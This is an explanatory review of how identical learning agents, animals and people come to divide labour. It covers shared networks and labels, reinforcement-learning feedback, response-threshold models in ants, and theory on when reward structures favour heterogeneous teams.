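If agents share a network, giving each one a label makes their observations permanently different. In Bridge, Fu and colleagues added each agent's number to its input, and the shared network performed as well as separate networks, scoring −0.48. The network could learn a different response for each agent. A fixed order of acting works in much the same way. Patil and colleagues found that a method in which agents act in a set order, each taking account of earlier agents' choices, also solved the XOR games it had trained on. They object that identical agents would first have to agree on the order, which poses the same problem.

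Different labels give identical agents different inputs, but a label has no effect unless the policy responds to it. In *Theory of Scene*, telling one language-model agent that it was the leader and another that it was the follower did not stop them choosing the same target when the task required their choices to differ. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable output, they completed no episodes of the competitive task.

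Labels can also affect learning without creating distinct roles. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained agents with a shared network to reach a single goal on a square grid. With labels, the whole team often reached the goal on small, sparse grids but rarely on crowded ones. Without labels, the success rate no longer depended on crowding, and no successful regime appeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents drive both coordination and its breakdown. But labels were not the only difference between the agents, because they also started on different squares. The experiment is good evidence that labels changed how the agents learned but weak evidence about roles, since the success rate measures whether all the agents arrived, not whether they did different jobs.

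### A shared random signal

Unlike private random numbers, a shared random signal, such as a coin toss every agent can see, cannot separate identical agents by itself. If two agents both follow the rule "clean on heads, eat on tails", they both go to the river to clean or both go to the orchard to eat. Even if the rule also uses each agent's private random numbers, both agents have the same probability of cleaning once they have seen the coin, so they choose different jobs at most half the time.

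The shared signal becomes useful when the agents already differ. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to choose opposite values, one −1 and the other +1, with each arrangement occurring half the time. Agents that made their random choices independently also produced the two wrong combinations, which by calculation occur half the time. When both agents could see a shared signal, their actions concentrated on the two correct combinations.

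Lee and colleagues prove that a single random bit is enough to reproduce the pattern exactly. When the bit is 0, the first agent chooses −1 and the second +1, and when it is 1, they swap. The agents need not exchange messages. They respond differently to the bit because each has its own weights, and the bit determines which of two compatible plans they follow.

A shared signal lets agents behave in ways that independent choices cannot produce. Wang and Lawry therefore exclude shared signals from their test of whether two agents are of the same type, noting that allowing them could change the result. In the XOR game, separate policies can already earn the full reward by sticking to one plan, so the signal makes behaviour more varied without increasing the reward. In a team of one cleaner and one eater, a shared coin toss each morning would let the two swap jobs without ever both going to the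 river. Their policies would always differ, even though neither agent would have a fixed job.

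## How does a small difference grow into a lasting role?

The usual explanation is a feedback loop that turns a chance difference between identical agents into a role. An agent that is rewarded for doing a job becomes more likely to do it again, and repetition may make it better at the job or quicker to take it up. The job also becomes less attractive to the other agents. If one agent keeps the river clean, for example, the others have little reason to leave the orchard.

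Lasting roles need both halves of this loop. If success strengthened habits but neither agent's presence discouraged the other, both agents could become eaters. With only the discouragement, they would avoid clashing, but nothing would bring the same agent back to the river the next day.

### Two learners and two jobs

Take the XOR game again, in which two agents earn a point only by choosing different jobs. Suppose each agent has a bag containing one token marked A and one marked B. In every round, each agent draws a token at random, does the job marked on it and returns the token. If the agents chose different jobs, each adds a new token of the kind it drew. Otherwise, the bags stay as they are. Economists use rules like this as a simple model of how people learn from rewards. Here is one possible run.

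| Round | First agent's job | Second agent's job | First agent's bag afterwards | Second agent's bag afterwards | Chance of different jobs next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 50% |
| 1 | A | B | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 56% |
| 2 | A | A | 2 A, 1 B | 1 A, 2 B | 56% |
| 3 | A | B | 3 A, 1 B | 1 A, 3 B | 63% |
| 4 | B | A | 3 A, 2 B | 2 A, 3 B | 52% |
| 5 | A | B | 4 A, 2 B | 2 A, 4 B | 56% |
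| 6 | A | B | 5 A, 2 B | 2 A, 5 B | 59% |

After round 1, the second agent draws B two times in three, so job A earns the first agent two-thirds of a point on average and job B earns it one-third. The more often each agent does its usual job, the more points the other earns by doing its own. In round 4, the agents earned their points with the jobs reversed, which made each less likely to draw its usual job.

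Setbacks become rarer as the bags fill. Suppose the agents have succeeded *k* times with the first agent on job A and *j* times with it on job B. The odds that their next success follows the first pattern are (*k* + 1)² to (*j* + 1)². The numbers are squared because both agents have to draw the matching token. A lead of three tokens to one therefore gives odds of nine to one. A known result about random draws of this type implies that one pattern eventually stops occurring. After a single success, there is already a 54% chance that the reverse pattern will never occur.

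A lone learner that earned a point whichever job it chose would have odds of *k* + 1 to *j* + 1, without the squares. It would form a habit too, but its share of time on job A could settle anywhere, with 20% as likely as 50% or 90%, and it would never give up either job completely. The presence of the other agent turns this partial preference into a lasting role.

The process can be slow. After 100 successes with one pattern and none with the other, each bag holds 101 tokens of one kind and 1 of the other, so the agents still clash in about 2% of rounds.

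### Crowded bars and markets

The same thing can happen in large groups. In the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, 100 people decide each week whether to go to a bar. Going is better than staying at home if fewer than 60 people go, and worse if more than 60 do. Everyone decides at the same time, without consulting the others. *The El Farol Bar Problem Revisited* (Whitehead, 2008) shows that if the people are reinforcement learners, in the long run they sort into one group that always goes and another that almost never does.

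Regulars have an advantage because the bar is slightly emptier for people who already go often. Suppose average attendance is 60. Someone who goes 90% of the time adds 0.9 to that average, so she can expect to meet 59.1 other people. Someone who goes 10% of the time can expect to meet 59.9. With 100 people the advantage is tiny, so we should expect sorting to take a long time.

Duffy and Hopkins (2005) studied a close relative of this problem in *Learning, Information, and Sorting in Market Entry Games*. Each player either enters a market or stays out. Staying out pays a fixed amount *v*, and entering pays

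*v* + *r*(*c* − *m*)

where *m* is the number of players who enter, *c* is the market's capacity and *r* sets how much crowding matters. Take six players with *v* = 8, *r* = 2 and *c* = 2.1. If two players enter, each gets 8.2. A third would reduce every entrant's payoff to 6.2, so it does better to stay out and take 8. There are 15 equilibria of this kind, one for each pair of entrants. In another equilibrium, every player enters with a probability of 22% and earns 8 on average.

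The equilibrium in which everyone behaves alike is unstable. If one player starts entering 32% of the time, any other player that enters can now expect 2.2 entrants, including itself, and a payoff of 7.8. The others learn to enter less often, which makes entering more profitable for the first player. Duffy and Hopkins showed that learning leads players away from this equilibrium and towards one in which some always enter and the rest never do.

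The group gains little from these roles. In the six-player example, two steady entrants and four steady abstainers earn a total of 48.4, compared with 48 when everyone enters at random. Roles can form even when they add less than 1% to the group's earnings, because the feedback works through each player's own payoff.

Earlier experiments with people had not clearly matched either kind of equilibrium. Duffy and Hopkins suspected that the games had been too short, so they ran longer ones. Players with minimal information began to approach an equilibrium with fixed roles only after close to 100 rounds, while players with full information reached one much faster. An experimenter who stopped after 20 or 30 rounds could easily have concluded that people do not settle into fixed roles.

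People can also use their sense of which divisions are obvious. In *Self-Organized Division of Cognitive Labor*, Andrade-Lotero and Goldstone (2021) had pairs of people repeatedly search a grid for a hidden target. Partners did best by searching different parts of the grid, but they could not negotiate who would search where. Most pairs finished with an efficient division. In the model the researchers fitted to the results, players were drawn towards patterns that stand out, such as one half of the grid. This narrows the choice of division, but the players still had to work out from earlier rounds who would take the left half and who would take the right.

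### Response thresholds

Biologists describe a similar process in terms of thresholds. Each task has a stimulus, such as the hunger of the larvae, which grows until somebody does the task. Each worker has a threshold for each task, and a worker with a low threshold responds to a weak stimulus. In the usual model, the probability that a worker takes up the task is

*T* = *s*² / (*s*² + θ²)

where *s* is the strength of the stimulus and θ is the worker's threshold. If the stimulus is 10, a worker with a threshold of 10 responds half the time and one with a threshold of 20 responds a fifth of the time. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2021), in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor*, use a general exponent in place of the 2. The higher the exponent, the more the threshold acts like a switch.

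Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, compare the response threshold model to housework. The person who is bothered by the smallest pile of dirty dishes does most of the washing up, so the pile rarely grows large enough to bother anyone else. A small difference in thresholds can produce a large difference in behaviour. But the difference has to exist already, so fixed thresholds do not explain how identical workers come to specialise.

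Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let the thresholds change with experience. A worker's threshold for a task falls at a rate ξ while she does it and rises at a rate φ while she does not. If she spends a fraction *x* of her time on the task, her threshold changes at the rate

(1 − *x*)φ − *x*ξ

which is zero when *x* = φ/(ξ + φ). In their main example ξ is 10 and φ is 1, so the break-even point is one-eleventh, or about 9% of her time. A worker who does more than that becomes more responsive, and one who does less becomes less responsive.

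One simulation had five identical workers and two tasks. Every threshold started at 500 on a scale from 1 to 1,000, and every worker initially spent 10% of her time on each task, just above the break-even point. Small random disturbances represented the slightly different conditions that each worker meets. Three workers came to specialise in the first task, spending about 55% of their time on it, and two in the second, spending about 80% of their time on it. All five spent about 5% of their time on the other task. Each task therefore received the same total effort, equal to 1.75 full-time workers. Demand determined this total, and the feedback determined how the workers divided it.

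Specialisation also depended on how fast the workers forgot. In simulations with 100 workers, slow forgetting made all of them highly responsive to both tasks, and fast forgetting produced no specialists at all. Workers divided the tasks only at forgetting rates in between. In *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers*, Liang and Cai (2026) built the rule into an optimisation algorithm and found that copying it directly made the division of labour disappear. The division lasted when the rule was changed so that a worker's threshold fell only if she succeeded more often than the colony as a whole.

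Theraulaz and colleagues also proposed a way to tell changing thresholds from fixed ones. In a simulated colony of 100, they removed the 50 specialists in one task and returned them later. If the absence lasted more than about 1,700 time units, some of the remaining workers took over the task. If it lasted more than about 3,700, the replacements tended to keep the task even after the specialists came back. Workers with fixed thresholds would return to their old jobs.

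It is less clear that evolution would produce such specialists. Duarte, Pen and colleagues simulated 1,000 colonies of 100 workers, whose thresholds were fixed for life but could evolve between generations. All workers began with the same thresholds. In the standard version, both thresholds evolved to zero in less than 4,000 generations, after which every worker was always busy and chose between the tasks at random. Some specialisation survived only when the researchers strongly favoured colonies that did three times as much of one task as of the other, and it was pronounced in only about a third of those colonies.

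A companion study, *Implications of Behavioral Architecture for the Evolution of Self-Organized Division of Labor* (Duarte, Scholtens and Weissing, 2012), replaced the thresholds with small neural networks and made workers lose time when they switched tasks. Specialisation evolved under a wider range of conditions when a worker's previous activity could influence its next choice. This suggests that evolution can favour feedback from experience where specialists save time, although the simulated workers did not change their networks by learning.

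### Sharing food

Feedback can work without learning. In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, Kreider, Janzen and colleagues (2022) simulated 100 individuals that either look for food or stay in the nest and care for the young. All begin with a nutrition level of 50 out of 100, which falls at the same rate whatever they do. Each individual follows a fixed rule, foraging when its nutrition level is low, and it senses that level with a small random error.

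To measure specialisation, they used a score from Duarte, Pen and colleagues:

*D* = *q* / (*p*₁² + *p*₂²) − 1

where *q* is the probability that an individual's next task is the same as its last, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions of work that go to each task. The score is 0 if individuals switch at random, −1 if they always alternate and 1 if they never switch.

Without sharing, *D* was −1. An individual got hungry, foraged, ate everything it found and went back to nursing until it was hungry again. When foragers split their food equally with nurses, *D* rose to about 0.6. A forager that gives away half its food soon gets hungry and has to go out again, while a nurse that receives food can put off foraging. If the two tasks are equally common, a score of 0.6 means that individuals repeat their last task 80% of the time, so they do the same task about five times in a row on average before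 switching.

The roles became permanent, with a *D* of 1, when better-fed individuals received a larger share of the food. Nurses were already better fed, so each meal widened the gap in nutrition, slowly at first and then quickly. The division of labour also became considerably stronger when nursing used 5% or 10% less energy than foraging.

The version without sharing, which serves as a control, had the same random errors as the others but produced strict alternation. Random errors can start a difference between individuals, but in this model only sharing makes it grow.

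These foragers and nurses would behave alike if they were equally hungry. Kreider and colleagues suggest testing whether this is true of real animals by equalising their nutrition and moving them to new groups. If foragers have lower thresholds for foraging, they should tend to forage again. If they differed from nurses only in hunger, their old job should not predict their new one.

### Ants with the same genes

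The clonal raider ant is well suited to testing these ideas. Its colonies have no queen, and the workers reproduce asexually in synchronised batches, so researchers can assemble groups of nearly identical ants of the same age. *Fitness benefits and emergent division of labour at the onset of group living* (Ulrich and colleagues, 2018) reports on groups of 1 to 16 ants followed with automated tracking. A division of labour appeared in groups as small as six. In larger groups, individual ants behaved more consistently and differed more from one another. The observations lasted 45 days, according to Rockefeller University's *Ant-y social*, so the differences were not just brief fluctuations.

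The result shows that ants with the same genes and age can specialise, but it doesn't show that feedback caused them to. *The emergence of division of labor among clonal ants* reports that the researchers expected to need a model with social interactions. The older model, in which each ant has slightly different thresholds from the start, easily reproduced their results. Ants with identical genes can still differ in small ways before an experiment begins.

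Defence against intruders shows the same pattern. *Division of labour in colony defence in a clonal ant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 77-day-old ants in colonies of four or eight. The researchers put a dead ant of another species into each colony three times, an hour apart, and recorded how readily each worker tried to sting it. Some ants never tried, while one tried in 13 of 18 encounters. In colonies of eight, the correlation between ants' ranks in consecutive trials rose from 0.28 for the first and second trials to 0.46 for the second and third. We would expect this increase if experience sharpened the differences, but the experiment did not control what each ant experienced. The researchers attribute the pattern to differences in thresholds.

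Differences in threshold cannot be the whole explanation either. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues tracked 120 ant colonies, some of which mixed two genotypes, ages or body sizes. If the ants differed only in their thresholds, mixing two types should make them behave less alike. This happened when large and small ants were mixed, but ants of different genotypes became more alike, and mixing ages had no clear effect. The researchers could reproduce all these patterns only by assuming that workers also differ in efficiency and that larvae differ in how much care they demand.

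The best evidence for feedback comes from experiments that manipulate experience directly. Liang and Cai cite a study by Ravary and colleagues on the same species, under its older name *Cerapachys biroi*, in which experience alone produced a lasting division of labour among otherwise identical workers. The researchers ensured that some ants always found prey and others never did. The successful ants kept foraging, while the unsuccessful ones switched to caring for the young.

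Experience also has lasting effects in another queenless ant. In *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance*, nurses that had switched to foraging readily went back to nursing, but foragers that had switched to nursing rarely returned to foraging. Ants normally move from nursing to foraging as they age, so age can explain why the former nurses went back but not why the former foragers kept nursing.

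Practice may make ants more willing to do a task without making them better at it. In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, Dornhaus (2008) measured how much work individual ants did per unit of time when collecting honey, protein and nest material and when carrying their young to a new nest. Specialists were no more efficient than generalists. McGregor and colleagues likewise found no gain in efficiency to make up for the inflexibility of their brood carriers, so a role can last even when the ant doesn't become more skilled at it.

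### When only the winner learns

In machine learning, the designer chooses the feedback, and Li chose competition as its source. Eight learners each keep separate estimates of how well five forecasting methods work in each condition. In every round, each learner uses the method that looks best for the current condition after some random variation in its estimates. Only the learner with the best result updates its estimates and increases its share for that condition.

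An early win gives a learner knowledge that its rivals lack, which helps it win again under the same condition. Over 500 rounds, the average specialisation index across six subjects, from cryptocurrency prices to air quality, was 0.33, well above the 0.13 for methods chosen at random. Competition therefore produced some specialisation, but less consistently than Li suggests. Li states that the index exceeded 0.30 in all six subjects, but the reported values were 0.26 for solar radiation and 0.29 for traffic.

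The headline average of 0.75 depends on a bonus. When the current condition is a learner's favourite, Li multiplies its reward by 1 + 0.3α, where α is the learner's share for that condition. A learner with a share of 0.8 gets 24% more, so it can beat a rival with a better forecast. Li describes the bonus as speeding up specialisation rather than causing it, but without the bonus the shares only record the learners' wins and have no effect on what they do. With it, past wins help a learner win again, and more than half of the final index appears only with the bonus.

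Li also offers a proof that competition makes identical learners unstable. It assumes that *k* learners who specialise in the same condition, or niche, share its value *V* equally, so each gets *V*/*k*. A learner in a crowded niche should therefore gain by moving to a less crowded one. But the proof gives a learner who joins a niche of *k* others a payoff of *V*/(*k* − 1), as if its arrival reduced the number of learners there, when the correct payoff is *V*/(*k* + 1).

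The error changes the conclusion. Suppose eight learners occupy four equally valuable niches in pairs, so each gets *V*/2. By Li's formula, a learner that moved to another niche would get the whole of *V*, but it would actually share that niche with two others and get *V*/3. No learner gains by moving, so the arrangement is stable even though each learner has an identical partner. According to Li's proposition, identical learners cannot be in equilibrium when there are more learners than niches. If that were true, eight specialists in four niches could never be stable, because some would have to share a niche.

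The corrected argument still supports a weaker claim, that competition spreads learners out until the niches are about equally crowded. If all eight learners crowd into one niche, each gets *V*/8, and a learner that leaves for an empty niche gets *V*. But this argument describes a different game from the one Li simulated, where learners cannot move between niches because all eight compete in every round.

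Li lists too high an index for all four example learners. The listed values are 0.58, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.60, but the formula gives 0.40, 0.52, 0.45 and 0.43. Elsewhere Li correctly calculates 0.52 for the same shares that the list scores at 0.71. The mistake makes these learners look considerably more specialised than they are, but they are illustrations, so it does not prove that the experimental averages are wrong.

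Li reports that the specialised populations forecast 26.5% better than populations in which every agent always used the single best method. That comparison shows the value of using different methods under different conditions. A single learner could also do this, since each one keeps separate estimates for every condition. Li acknowledges not having tested a forecaster that always switches to the best method.

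### How group size and model size affect timing

Davtyan and colleagues created the feedback by letting image networks choose which of them trains on each picture. For each batch, one network, chosen at random, acts as the requester. Its router, a small network attached to it, picks a helper for each picture, and the helper trains on that picture. The router earns a reward when information from the helper improves the requester's own attempt. A network with a slight lead on flowers therefore receives more flowers, trains on them and extends its lead. Unlike the ants that Dornhaus studied, these specialists get better with practice.

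This half of the loop was not enough on its own. When the researchers removed a penalty that encourages routers to spread pictures evenly, the routers settled on a single network within four epochs (passes through the training data), and that network became the best on 90% of pictures. The penalty has the same effect as crowding in El Farol. An even spread was not enough either, since networks that received random pictures had equal workloads but barely specialised.

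Davtyan and colleagues compared populations of four, six and eight networks and found that larger populations specialised later. They attribute the delay to the routers, each of which learns only when its own network is the requester. That happens in a quarter of batches with four networks and an eighth with eight. The larger populations still performed slightly better in the end.

Larger networks specialised earlier. The researchers trained populations of four networks with 14, 43 or 103 million weights each. They suggest that larger networks pass on more informative signals, so the routers can distinguish good helpers from bad ones sooner. However, the largest networks ended up less specialised, with a final score of 0.84 compared with 0.93 for the other two sizes.

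The timing also varied a good deal by chance. In the main run, four medium-sized networks took 72 epochs to reach a specialisation score of 0.8. With three other seeds, the same set-up took 28, 28 and 32 epochs. Only this set-up was repeated, so it is uncertain how much of the difference between population sizes or model sizes was due to the choice of seed.

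## Which rewards and environments make specialisation pay?

Feedback can give agents lasting roles that barely benefit the group, as in the six-player market game. Whether specialists are worth having depends on how the reward combines the agents' work and on what is hard for a single agent to do in the environment.

### How a reward combines effort

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out which rewards favour teams whose members act differently. In their model, each agent has one unit of effort to spread over several tasks. An inner rule, *T*, turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task. An outer rule, *U*, combines the task scores into one reward for the whole team:

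*R* = *U*(*T*(*a*₁), *T*(*a*₂), …)

where *a*₁ lists how much effort each agent puts into the first task, *a*₂ does the same for the second, and so on. Both rules ignore the order of the numbers they combine, so all agents and all tasks count equally, and extra effort never lowers the reward.

The inner rule might be the maximum if one agent can finish a task alone, such as switching off an alarm, because only the best effort counts. It would be the sum or the average for a task like shovelling snow, where everyone's work adds up. The outer rule might be the average if each task is worth something by itself, or the minimum if the team needs every task done.

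The heterogeneity gain, Δ*R*, is the best reward a team can get when its members may differ, minus the best it can get when they all divide their effort in the same way. Suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two agents' efforts on it, and the reward is the average of the two scores. If each agent takes a different task, both tasks score 1 and the reward is 1. In a uniform team, both agents put *c* into the first task and 1 − *c* into the second. The second agent's effort adds nothing to either score, so the scores are *c* and 1 − *c*, and the reward is 0.5 whatever *c* is.

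Suppose each task's score is the average effort the agents put into it, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. Specialising then increases the reward only if agents can't split their effort between tasks. When they can, two specialists give each task an average effort of 0.5, but so do two agents that each divide their effort equally. When they can't, two agents that behave identically must both choose the same task, which leaves the other task's score and the team's reward at 0, while specialists still get 0.5.

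| Effort that sets the task score | Task score that sets the reward | Can agents divide their effort? | Best team | Best uniform team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Average | Either way | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best | Lowest | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best | Lowest | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | Lowest | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | Lowest | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | Average | Either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
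| Best | Best | Either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row is the XOR game, where a shared policy can earn 0.5 by tossing a coin. The gain is 1 because the definition requires every agent in a uniform team to choose the same task, so the gain can overstate what a team loses by sharing a policy.

### Three theorems about unequal effort

The general results depend on majorization, a way of comparing lists of numbers that have the same total. One list majorizes another if we can turn the first into the second by moving amounts from larger entries to smaller ones. For example, (1, 0) majorizes (0.7, 0.3), which majorizes (0.5, 0.5). For longer lists, we can sort both from largest to smallest and check that the running total of the first never falls below that of the second.

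A rule is Schur-convex if its result never falls when a list becomes more unequal in this sense, and Schur-concave if its result never rises. The sum of squares is Schur-convex, and gives 1, 0.58 and 0.5 for the three lists above. The sum of square roots is Schur-concave, and gives 1, 1.38 and 1.41. A plain sum gives 1 each time, so it is both. A strictly Schur-convex or strictly Schur-concave rule has no such ties.

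All three theorems assume at least two agents, at least two tasks and effort that agents can divide as they like.

The first shows that the gain is positive if the inner rule is strictly Schur-convex and the outer rule rises whenever any one task score rises. The exception is when every best uniform arrangement puts the whole team on a single task. The proof starts with the best uniform team and concentrates the effort on each task in as few agents as possible, without changing the task's total. This makes the efforts on at least one task more unequal, so that task's score rises, and no other score falls.

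According to the second theorem, the gain is zero if the inner rule is Schur-concave. If every agent in a team switches to the team's average division of effort, each task still gets the same total effort, now spread evenly across agents, so no task's score falls. This argument requires that agents can divide their effort between tasks, which is why the all-or-nothing example above could have a gain even though its inner rule was an average.

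The third theorem concerns the outer rule. Suppose task scores are never negative, a task nobody works on scores 0, and the scores always add up to the same total. If the outer rule is strictly Schur-convex, the gain is zero, because the best plan is to concentrate the whole total in one task, and a uniform team can do that by assigning every agent to it.

The minimum does not meet the conditions of the first theorem, because raising one of two equal scores leaves the minimum unchanged. Amir and colleagues calculated the gains for such rules directly.

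Many inner rules add up a function of each agent's effort. Such a rule is strictly Schur-convex if the function is strictly convex, meaning that each extra bit of effort adds more than the last. For example, a task's score could be the sum of the squared efforts, and the reward the sum of the square roots of the scores. Two agents that specialise in different tasks then get a reward of 2, while two agents that divide their time in the same way get 1.41, whatever the division.

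In the toy version of Cleanup, only the total time spent on each job matters, so taking turns works as well as fixed roles. Having to walk between the river and the orchard favours specialists, because a player that splits its time between them gets less done than one that stays in one place.

Two standard games show how the value of specialisation depends on whether each agent can divide its effort. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, commanders spread troops over several battlefields, and only the team's total on each battlefield counts, so commanders gain nothing by dividing their troops differently from one another. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food by standing next to or on it, so each can work on only one item at a time. If one agent is enough for each item, five agents that all go to the same item collect one item per step, while five that spread out over five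 items collect all five.

### Tests with trained agents

To test these results, Amir and colleagues trained some teams with a separate network for each agent and others with one shared network, and measured the gain as the difference in reward between the two kinds of team. They began with one-step games in which agents observed nothing and chose how to divide their effort. With four agents, four tasks and all-or-nothing effort, every measured gain equalled the calculated one. With divisible effort, the two largest measured gains were 0.69 and 0.72, slightly below the calculated 0.75.

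Separate networks sometimes did worse than a shared one. In a game with eight agents and eight tasks, under one reward scheme, teams scored only if every agent chose the same task. The calculated gain from using separate networks was zero, but teams that used them earned 0.75 less on average than teams with a shared network, which agree on a task automatically. The researchers attribute the shortfall to limited training time.

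Later experiments used the same rules in three simulated environments. In multi-goal capture, agents move towards goals, and an agent's effort on a goal depends on how close it is. In tag, two agents chase two programmed opponents among obstacles, and effort is 1 for a capture and 0 otherwise. In football, two agents have to deal with both the ball and an opponent. The football agents also receive an ordinary reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the opponent away from it, so the theory covers only part of their reward. The table shows the average gains, which are on a different scale in each environment.

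| Effort that sets the task score | Task score that sets the reward | Goal capture | Tag | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Lowest | 0.21 | 3.47 | 1.76 |
| Best | Average | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1.18 |
| Average | Lowest | 0.01 | 1.68 | – |
| Average | Average | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |

The third row is the most informative because the same reward produced no gain in goal capture, where effort is divisible, but a large gain in tag, where effort is all-or-nothing. The 0.36 in tag is weaker evidence, because the standard deviation across nine seeds was 1.44.

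In goal capture with two goals, the agents' paths show that the gain came from splitting up. Under the reward in the first row, agents with separate networks took sharply diverging paths and covered one goal each, while agents with a shared network both headed for the midpoint between the goals.

The researchers also built an algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), that searches for environments in which differences between agents increase the team's reward. It trains two teams in the same simulated environment, one whose agents have separate networks and one whose agents share a network, and measures the gap between their rewards. It then calculates how small changes to the environment's settings would affect the gap, and adjusts the settings to widen it. Both teams continue training in the altered environment, and the cycle repeats. Adjusting the settings to narrow the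 gap instead finds environments where a shared network is good enough.

In goal capture, HetGPS adjusted two settings, one for the inner rule and one for the outer. Each rule was a weighted average that gave more weight to large numbers when its setting was positive and to small numbers when the setting was negative. Starting from plain averages, HetGPS made the inner setting positive and the outer one negative, in line with the theory. It did the same when the inner setting started at −5 and the outer at 5.

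This rule does not quite fit the theory, because extra effort can lower the score. At a setting of 5, efforts of 1 and 0 score 0.993, but efforts of 1 and 0.1 score 0.990. HetGPS also found the recommended pattern with sums of powers, which do not have this problem. But the researchers had already chosen rules whose curvature a single number controls. The experiment shows that the search works, but it found no kind of environment that the theory did not already cover.

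### When agents can see one another

The gain in goal capture also depended on what the agents could observe. When agents had sensors that detected their teammates, the gain shrank as the sensors' range grew, until it disappeared. Agents with a shared network could then use one another's positions to choose different goals.

The team still had to split up to earn the full reward, so differences in behaviour were as valuable as before, but the agents no longer needed separate networks to produce them. As with the corridor robots, either agent could have done the other's job if they had swapped places. A designer can therefore conclude from a positive heterogeneity gain that agents should do different things at a given moment, but not that each agent should have a permanent role.

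The theory also compares only the best possible outcomes and does not show that learners will reach them. Training can fall far short, as it did for the eight agents that failed to agree on a task. Amir and colleagues list this gap as an open question, along with the effect of an environment's physical constraints. Such constraints can make specialists useful even when the reward does not favour them.

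### Team-wide and individual reward

Whether agents discover a useful division of labour can depend on who receives the reward. Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa (2004), in *Learning and Measuring Specialization in Collaborative Swarm Systems*, studied this in simulated robots that pulled sticks out of the ground. A robot could lift a stick only partway and needed a second robot to finish, so it held the stick and waited. Each robot learned only how long to wait before giving up. It tried a longer or shorter wait, kept the change if its reward improved and otherwise reversed it.

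With four sticks and four or fewer robots, every robot could end up holding a different stick, leaving none free to help. These teams did better if some robots waited longer than others. With six robots there was usually a spare helper, and teams whose members could learn different waiting times did slightly worse than teams whose members all waited equally long. The value of specialists depended on the ratio of robots to sticks.

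The researchers compared a team-wide reward for the number of sticks the team pulled out with an individual reward for each successful collaboration. Both led to specialisation in the basic task. When a stick needed four pulls in succession, robots with individual reward did worse, because a robot was rewarded for handing over a stick even if nobody finished pulling it out. When a stick needed four robots at once and there were few robots, those with individual reward did better. Under team-wide reward, the robots all settled on waits of about 300 seconds. The researchers suggest that the individual reward, which was noisier, made the robots' waiting times diverge.

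Later work found that sharing rewards helps roles form in small teams but becomes less useful as teams grow. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) gave each agent the average of its team's rewards. In a team of two, a cleaner in Cleanup receives half the reward for every apple its partner picks, so it has a reason to keep cleaning. In a team of 100, it would receive a hundredth, and its reward would be nearly the same whatever it did. The researchers prove that the average reward carries less information about any one agent's actions as the team grows.

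In the Cleanup experiments, teams of two and four earned the most, with half the agents cleaning and half picking apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, but two of them tended to clean the same stretch of river. But the number of agents on the map grew with team size, so crowding may explain some of the decline in earnings.

*Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) avoids this problem by always using six agents. When all six shared one reward, they specialised in the wrong proportions, with four usually cleaning and two picking. When they formed two teams of three or three teams of two, two usually cleaned and four picked, and the population earned more reward.

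Individual reward can also improve performance without evidence that agents take on different roles. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that simulated drone networks had higher success rates with individual reward than with shared reward at all five task densities. It attributes the gap to the difficulty of telling which drone contributed when reward is shared, but it does not compare what each drone did.

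A team-wide reward can work in large systems if one policy decides how to divide the work. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a shared policy assigns copies of itself to jobs and learns from collective rewards. During training on software engineering, the share of copies in building roles fell by 25.8 percentage points, while the share in lead roles rose by 11.5 points and in checking roles by 13.5. In business simulations, the policy assigned more copies to managing risk. The best mix of jobs evidently varied by field, but these figures do not show whether individual rewards would have led to the same mix.

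Fixed roles can also prevent agents from learning behaviour the group needs. *Modelling Cooperation in Network Games with Spatio-Temporal Complexity* (2021) describes a simulated supply chain with four processing centres, each run by one agent. Agents that always trained in the same position learned to stand at their post and collect some reward. Agents learned to care for the other centres only if they trained in different positions, which took longer.

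### Crowding and the cost of switching

If agents compete for space or food, the best spot attracts more agents and becomes less rewarding. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018) built this effect into training in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*. They divided 960 agents into "species", each with its own network, and spread them over many copies of an environment, called islands. When a species scored well on an island, more of its members went there, so the island became more crowded.

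One of their games, Clamity, tested whether crowding makes agents explore. Each agent starts as a larva that can swim until it chooses to settle. It then grows a shell and earns food in proportion to the shell's size, but shells that touch earn nothing. Richer feeding places lie more than ten steps away. Agents that trained alone settled at once and never learned to reach them. In a crowd, agents swam outwards to avoid one another and found the richer places, and they still swam to them when tested alone. Crowding led to a better policy but not to different roles, since every member of a species learned the same policy.

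A second game, Allelopathy, gave agents a reason to keep one role. Two types of shrub suppress each other's growth. An agent's reward rises with each shrub of the same type it eats in a row, and drops back to 1 when it changes type. If the reward rises by 1 each time, an agent gets 55 points from ten shrubs of one type, but only 10 from ten shrubs of alternating types. Agents that specialise in different types also help each other, because each eats the shrubs that suppress the other's food.

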